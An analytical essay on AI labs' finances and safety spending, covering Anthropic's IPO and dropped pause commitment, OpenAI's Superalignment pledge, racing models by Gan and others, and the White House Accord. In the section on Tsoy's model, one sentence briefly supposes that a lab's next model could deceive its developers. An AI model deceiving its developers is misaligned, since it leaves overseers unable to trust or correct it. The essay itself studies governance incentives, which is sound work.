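The adjusted margin leaves out staff pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations, which came to $2 billion in the third quarter. Pay in shares is a real cost, because staff would want more cash without it. With all costs included, Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on its operations in nine months.

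Anthropic could be earning rents despite this loss, because it makes a large margin on its sales. Gan estimates that paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. That compute would have cost about $2.4 billion, and the customers paid $16.3 billion. Anthropic therefore had at least 85% of its revenue left after paying for the chips that served them, and it spent this money on research, staff and growth. Rivals may already be reducing this margin. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

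Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and $3.45 billion was left after capital spending, according to Tully. But most of its cash came from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported.

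So a lack of money doesn't limit Anthropic's safety work. If it spent $390 million on safety compute in the first half of the year, the higher of the two rough estimates given earlier, it could have tripled that spending with less than a quarter of its spare cash flow.

High profits make safety work easier to pay for, but they also make it more expensive, because chips are harder to get than cash. Anthropic pays much more for short-term compute than for compute under long contracts, and if it takes chips from customers instead, it loses sales. On the figures above, each dollar of compute that served paying customers earned at least $6.70 in revenue. In the worked example, the profitable lab stops outspending the struggling one once a dollar of safety work costs it $7.50 in total, including lost sales. The inputs to that example were invented, and Anthropic could take chips from research or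 from its least valuable customers, so the comparison shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

### A model held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find thousands of unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies so that they could fix their software first, instead of selling the model to everyone. This is the best evidence that a financial cushion helps a lab put safety ahead of sales. Anthropic had other models to sell, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter. A lab with one good model and a failing funding round would have found it much harder to keep that model off the market.

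The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. Some critics thought the warning was meant to raise Anthropic's value before its share sale. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, but was less sure that the model had a practical advantage in finding them. The warning was probably more than a sales pitch, although a lab can also benefit from publicity about a real danger. Anthropic was also short of chips, so it might not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone anyway. On June 9, after forgoing general sales for about two months, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

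The restriction didn't fully work either. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic had lost sales by being cautious and still hadn't made the model secure.

Anthropic gave up other revenue in a dispute with the American government. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could also drive away other customers. A company with little other income might have accepted the government's terms.

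Profits aren't necessary for this kind of restraint, though. OpenAI was short of money when it released GPT-2 in stages, but it also had few sales to lose. A poor lab with no product may find it as easy to wait as a rich lab with several products, and waiting may be hardest for a lab whose survival depends on its next release.

### A promise dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause training stronger models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, the same month it fell out with the government.

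One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter measures. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Another reason was that governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and it doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

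Anthropic's other reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a promise by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider. It argues that if a careful lab stops, less careful ones take the lead, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

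Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if a lab keeps it when pausing is expensive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $183 billion in September 2025, when the promise still stood. It removed the promise in the month investors valued it at $380 billion.

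Those dates don't show that wealth caused the change, and Tech Trenches doesn't claim they do. Anthropic kept the promise in place while its value rose 46-fold. Over the same years its models became more capable and its rivals stronger, and either could explain the decision. A better explanation may be that the promise required almost no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was close to requiring a pause. By 2026 a pause was a real possibility, and the company had far more to lose from one. If a pause had held Anthropic's revenue at its first-quarter level for the next three months, the company would have lost $6.8 billion in revenue, about 17 times the upper estimate of its spending on safety compute for the whole half-year. An actual pause would have cost less, because some of the growth came from models already on sale.

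The change was also less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that from its second version on, the old policy let Anthropic relax its safety measures if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause.

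Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to try to match a competitor's better safety measures if they cost about the same. It mostly gave up future measures. For example, it recommended that the whole industry protect model files against theft by governments, instead of committing to do so alone.

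So the level and share of Anthropic's safety spending may not have changed in February 2026. Adequacy would suffer later, if Anthropic built a model it couldn't make safe and released it anyway. That may happen soon. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The old policy would have required Anthropic to argue, before its models got that far, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, while version 3.0 requires it to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as non-binding.

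Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a fair defence of the change, but it means accepting that the company would have broken its promise.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI had faced a similar conflict between a promise and its growth. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

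*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

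The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promised amount also didn't grow as OpenAI's compute did. If a lab's compute triples in the year after such a pledge, 20% of the old amount is less than 7% of the new total, and one year's share, a quarter of that, is about 1.7%. The lab could therefore give a team 1 to 2% of its current compute and say it was spreading the pledge evenly over the four years. OpenAI didn't offer Kahn that defence or respond to his request for comment.

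OpenAI was becoming more valuable during these months. A gentic.news summary of the New Yorker article mentions an $86 billion share deal with the investment firm Thrive Capital. The case fits the idea of profits as a prize, because OpenAI had a leading product and scarce chips, and it couldn't use the chips it gave to long-term research for customers or the next model. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

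But office politics may have mattered as much as money. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, was also on the board, and in November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after that, and that the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start, which fits the commercial explanation better.

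The end of the team didn't necessarily end its research. OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups. Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that safety researchers might have more influence in the main research division than in a separate team, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Altman and Brockman said they wanted close links between safety and capability work, and more emphasis on testing the models then in development. Such testing helps OpenAI sell its next model, while research on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet is easier to postpone because it has no customers.

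### A lab with a rich parent

Google DeepMind doesn't depend on its own sales or on funding rounds, because it belongs to Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. The available evidence doesn't show that DeepMind is more careful than other labs, as we would expect if profits alone made a lab careful. Safety made up a slightly larger share of DeepMind's publications by 2025, but OpenAI's share also rose while it was losing money. DeepMind and OpenAI both adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic, so adopting a framework evidently doesn't require large profits.

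Google's wealth has not always made it wait to release a model. In March 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, weeks before publishing the customary safety documentation. Google said that it had tested the model and that the release was experimental. A few months later, xAI, whose finances were very different, did the same with Grok 4, releasing the model before its safety documentation.

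Alphabet's profits come mostly from advertising, much of it beside search results, and chatbots threaten that business. A rich parent company can therefore be under as much pressure to move quickly as a start-up. Alphabet also resembles the banks in Martynova and colleagues' model, whose stable core business let them finance larger gambles elsewhere. But the risk that an AI disaster could damage its enormous existing business should make Alphabet more careful. Its accounts don't show what DeepMind spends on safety, so outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

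### When customers pay for safety

A lab doesn't need large profits to invest in safety if its customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's.

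The model has four steps. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/x^β

where x is the total amount of useful safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much poor training costs the firm, and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. The provider's training counts towards x for every firm, but it is less useful than a firm's own because it isn't designed for that firm's work.

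Each firm adds training until another unit costs as much as it saves. This gives a target for total training, x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of training and A is how much the firm's profit depends on its costs. If the target is 100 units, the firm adds 60 when the provider supplies 40, but only 30 when the provider supplies 70.

Competition raises A, because a firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Since part of that firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense, the firms together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. With five firms selling similar services (a similarity of 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm's target is about 1.9 times the level best for the industry. That isn't necessarily too much for society. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that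 accidents do to consumers.

However, competition also reduces the firms' profits and sales, which makes safety training less valuable to each of them. In some cases, more competition therefore leads to less safety overall.

The provider has the opposite problem. It pays for safety training before it bargains over fees, so it can't make the firms cover the cost. It receives only part of the benefit, depending on its bargaining power. All the firms would gain if they paid it to do more safety training, but each negotiates separately and none has a reason to pay on the others' behalf.

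The table gives an example with five firms that pay by subscription. The provider's training costs 1/32 as much per unit as a firm's own, but its usefulness grows only with the square root of the amount of training.

| Provider's share of the benefit | Training by provider | Useful units for each firm | Units each firm adds | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 40 | 60 | 350 |
| 80% | 4,096 | 64 | 36 | 308 |
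| 100% (best for the industry at this target) | 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 300 |

A provider that receives half the benefit does only a quarter of the training that would be best. The chatbots are equally safe in all three rows because the firms make up the difference, though at a higher cost. But if the provider does so much training that the firms add nothing, its underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe.

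Bargaining power can also link profits to safety spending. A lab with few rivals can negotiate higher fees, so it keeps more of the benefit of making its model safer and has more reason to do so. In Tsoy's model, greater bargaining power raises both the lab's profits and its safety investment. A price war would lower both.

Tsoy limits the model to ordinary errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and says that it doesn't cover catastrophic risks. That limit matters because a travel agency can correct a chatbot's bad advice, but it can't protect the lab's model files from thieves or check whether the lab's next model deceives its developers. The agency wouldn't pay much extra to prevent a disaster that harmed only other people. Tsoy's model also has only one provider, so it leaves out competition between labs.

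In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the provider or to the firms. They also reduce profits, and a standard that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider could correct its underinvestment without that risk, but it would need funding.

### Who decides how Anthropic uses its profits?

Whether profits pay for caution also depends on who controls them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with other considerations, including the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors who delay a profitable model, because stockholders can't easily claim that the directors had a duty to release it, but it doesn't require a delay. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains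 that this legal form lets a board weigh the public interest but doesn't make directors accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so someone harmed by Anthropic's models can't sue under it.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now has the right to choose a majority. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy also gives the trustees a say when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from other labs' models, the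 trust and the board must both approve its risk report.

Some groups can overrule the trust. Before the company published the details, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trustees seem better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

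Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters through a single special share, although not on the directors whom the trust elects. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company and can do so without losing this control. They lose it only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share. An investor who wanted Anthropic to cut its safety staff and raise its margin could not outvote them.

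This arrangement protects safety work from other people's impatience, but not from the founders' own judgment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will fall behind its rivals if it doesn't get AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A founder who has given away most of a fortune could still believe that Anthropic must stay ahead for the world's sake, and rules about share ownership wouldn't remove that motive.

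Public shareholders have few votes, but they can lower the share price by selling. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the money it needs for about $900 billion of compute commitments, and would reduce the value of the shares it pays its staff. Quarterly forecasts also add pressure, since workplace injuries are most common at firms that only just meet them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a legal duty to the public. The shares sold above the expected price range, so the duty didn't deter buyers, but nobody knows whether they would have paid more for a company without it.

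OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows the risk of relying on legal control. Its non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff rebelled, and the board had to reverse its decision or let the company collapse. According to gentic.news, the money at stake included Microsoft's investment and employees' chance to sell their shares. The more valuable OpenAI became, the more its staff and investors had to lose from a board that put safety first. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and their votes could help the founders overrule the trust.

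Investors can also weaken a promise when they first invest. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had pushed for a clause in OpenAI's charter that required it to stop competing with and start helping any rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely. As Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew.

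None of Anthropic's arrangements reserves any money for safety. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap, which they think would cost relatively little. A fixed sum would protect safety work in a slump but would soon be small relative to revenue in a boom. A fixed share of revenue would rise and fall with sales.

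## How does racing for the lead change what a lab spends?

A lab loses more by holding back when a rival is close behind. The worked example earlier used an invented number, c, for the lead a lab loses with each dollar of safety work. Economists have also built models in which this loss comes from the rivalry itself, so each lab's decision changes how much the others lose by being cautious. In most of these models, labs invest in safety mainly by delaying rather than by spending money.

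### A single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

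A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is what the team loses by not winning. After a disaster, everyone gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but the loss can also be commercial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first isn't a large advantage.

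Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the next one, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. The runner-up is better off overtaking if s − 0.2 > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > 0.2/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety at or below 0.2/e.

| Loss if a rival wins (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
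|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader has the same technology and the same lead in every row. A larger prize for arriving first makes the runner-up more willing to cut safety, so the leader has to cut safety too.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. AI labs face weaker versions of all three.

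### More firms, less safety

The number of competitors also affects how much labs invest in safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

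When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $100 billion. On average, the winner expects to lose $80 billion. But if a rival builds the same AGI, a firm that stayed out expects to lose $120 billion, which is $40 billion more than if it had won, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize.

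Whether extra money makes firms safer depends on the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also improve safety when there are few firms, because each can afford both speed and safety, but they raise the danger in a crowded race. This could help explain why profits have had mixed effects on labs' caution, although the model is theoretical and nobody knows what the critical number is for real labs.

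### When rivals can respond

Firms in a long race can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can race, pause or go at any speed in between, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. Once the more advanced firm's models get ahead of that knowledge, and not before, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

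Suppose a racing firm raises its own profits by 4% a month and lowers its rival's by 3%, and safety knowledge improves half as fast as a racing firm's models. If both firms race, their profits grow by 1% a month. If both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, their profits grow by 0.5%. Racing together therefore adds 0.5% a month, and the firms will accept up to that much danger in return. A firm whose rival never slows down would give up 2% a month by slowing alone, which is half of the 4%. If the danger is constant once models get ahead of safety knowledge, the outcome depends on whether that danger is below 0.5% a month, between 0.5% and 2%, or above 2%.

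| Danger per month | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | They race, and joint restraint can't last |
| 0.5–2% | They race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 2% | Joint restraint can last, and constant racing can't |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead. The top row may be more worrying for everyone else. The firms count only their own profits, so they would still race at a 0.4% monthly risk of disaster, which adds up to a 21% chance over five years.

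Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can race in secret. A firm whose internal models stay hidden for six months could build a three-month lead in this example before its rival noticed. If firms discount future profits by 2% a month, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the longest hidden period at which restraint can hold is almost two years when the danger is 1% a month, but only about four and a half months when it is 0.6%. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR reveal their internal progress.

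Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Their teams choose safety only once, so a team that knows it is barely ahead cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to threaten a rival that stops cooperating. Labs release new AI models every few months and can react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation.

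### Gan's race between three labs

None of these models estimates how much faster real labs might go because of their rivalry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts this for three equal labs in the takeoff period. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A lab tries to maximise

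e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

The first part is the chance that no catastrophe occurs, where H is the total hazard from all three labs over the period. The second part discounts later profits at a rate r of 0.25% a month, where T is the month in which the lab finishes. The last part is what the lab has at the end, which is a basic value B and a probability p of winning a commercial prize Π, which Gan sets at three times B.

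Finishing early helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

A lab that finishes a month later loses 0.25% of its expected value from the wait and 2.5% from its worse odds of winning. A fall of 0.0275 in H would make up for this. But the lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so it accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would lower H by at least three times as much, or 0.0825. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a lab's speed adds to its rivals.

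A common rule would set one research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined value. Some lab wins the prize however fast the labs move, so the industry gains nothing from the contest. The calculation also includes all the hazard. Under this rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by as little as 0.0025, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab would need.

| | Fall in H that justifies a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
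|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 0.0275 | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of the hazard | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule serves the labs' own interests. It would delay their profits by 51 months, reducing their value by about 12%, but it would raise the labs' chance of surviving to collect them from 25% to 94%. The labs' combined expected value would more than triple. The rule leaves out harm to the public and the benefits people would lose by waiting longer for better AI.

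Research at 0.06% of compute still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. A milder rule that delayed the finish by no more than a year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

### How much of the race is about the prize?

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. How much of that drop is due to the contest depends on the order in which the changes are made. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the drop. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the drop.

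The share of the gap attributed to each cause depends on which cause is removed first, because the two multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. Removing either cause therefore removes most of the race. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

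In Gan's model, the race gets faster as more labs join. Two labs would put 11% of their compute into capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would put in 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although each lab in Gan's model keeps its own compute when another joins, so the industry's total compute grows.

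The two models differ on whether one careful lab can slow the rest. UChicago Harris explains that rivals should slow down if a lab credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's baseline, a small step back by one lab has almost no effect on the others. If one lab slows to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. This supports part of Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause alone, although a reduction of that size would still be an enormous benefit.

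Open publication is another way to end the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### What more safety spending achieves

Gan also makes every lab spend a larger share of its compute on safety but lets each lab choose its speed. The labs take the extra compute from what they use to serve customers.

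| Safety's share of compute | Research share the labs choose | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points. If the labs didn't respond and research stayed at 50%, the chance would be about 46% by Gan's formulas, so the labs undo roughly a quarter of the benefit by going faster. The limited rule that delays the finish by up to a year lowers the chance slightly more than the 25% share does, with safety still at 5%.

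In the bottom row, labs leave no compute for customers. Gan's labs can do this because their only income comes at the end. A real lab needs customers to pay for its chips, so it probably couldn't speed up this much unless investors covered its costs. The 53.6% figure may therefore understate what safety spending could achieve.

### How money changes the race

The industry's finances affect this race mainly through the size of the prize and the rate at which investors discount later profits. The first three rows below are Gan's results, and the last follows from the same formula.

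| Prize as share of industry value | Return investors want | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% a year | 8% | 49% |
| 50% (baseline) | 3% a year | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 3% a year | 95% | 81% |
| 50% | 33% a year | 95% | 81% |

A slump could slow the race by shrinking the prize, but it could also speed it up by making investors less patient. A boom has the opposite effects. The result for a real lab would depend on whether the prize or investors' patience changed more.

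A return of 3% a year is low for a risky young company. If investors wanted 33% a year, even labs following the common rule would put 3.1% of compute into capability research and accept a 33% chance of catastrophe. An agreement among labs that are desperate for quick returns might therefore still allow development that is far too fast for everyone else.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 18-month race, the three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose a value for the head start that produced that share. The finding therefore estimates how much a common rule would change this scenario, but it isn't evidence that real labs are racing at this speed for this reason.

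Nobody has measured the value of a head start, and the results are sensitive to it. If it were half as large, the labs would put about 8% of their compute into research, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95%.

The labs also can't change speed partway through, although most of the danger comes at the end. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same takeoff scenario, Gan calculates that the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the finish. One month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. Labs that could move quickly early on and slow down near the end might get most of the benefit in much less than 69 months.

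As in a slump, delay helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra months. If they learned nothing, labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

Gan can't make the model fit the assumed race if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value for the head start makes labs settle on 50%. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so finishing early avoids a lot of exposure and delay is worth less. With the original value for the head start, labs facing a 9- or 12-month period race at 95%. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months, so some are below that threshold.

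The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because labs would then spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, although those don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

Gan's lower case of 25% changes the explanation for the race more than it changes the direction of the results.

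| | Starting chance of 75% | Starting chance of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

When the danger is lower, a smaller prize is enough to make labs race at 50%, so the hazard they ignore becomes the larger cause of the race on average. The conclusion that a common rule would reduce danger holds in both cases, but the claim that the prize is the main reason for the race holds only in the more dangerous case.

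### The White House Accord

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to assign an internal team to make sure those controls work. Each also agreed to hire an independent auditor and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

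The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

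Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed. A lab that passes every audit still improves its odds of winning the prize by finishing a month earlier, and it counts only a third of the added hazard. Audits could push labs to spend more on safety or to spend more effectively, but in the model labs respond to both by speeding up. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change the incentive to speed up.

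One can still make a reasonable case for the accord. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share to 25%, the resulting fall from 75% to 53.6% would be well worth having, though the accord sets no minimum share. Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor discovers that a particular AI system is dangerous and persuades the board to delay it, which would slow the lab directly. Gan accepts that the model doesn't show how well monitoring and oversight work.

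Audits could also make a later agreement on speed possible. Fudenberg and Koh argue that labs are more likely to hold back if they can quickly discover that a rival has not. An auditor who already knows a lab's models and computing records would be well placed to check whether it is keeping to a limit on research. But the audits would restrain rival labs only if each learned what auditors found about the others, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

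Supporters of the accord have also made a commercial argument. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If customers trust audited labs more, safety work could increase sales rather than reduce them, at least when it prevents failures customers care about. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and it leaves room for future laws.

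The record of voluntary promises is a reason for doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that labs' voluntary safety measures remain effective over time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped or failed to deliver promises that became expensive. A promise to hire an auditor costs less to keep than a promise to pause, so the companies may well keep it, but for the same reason it may do little to slow them down.

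### Who could set a common rule?

Labs would have trouble agreeing on a speed limit by themselves. If they all kept to the pace set by Gan's common rule, each lab would gain by secretly going faster. An agreement between competitors to delay their products could also break American antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even the possibility of an investigation may deter labs from useful cooperation, and proposes new laws or official guidance to protect such cooperation. Gan suggests treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or sales.

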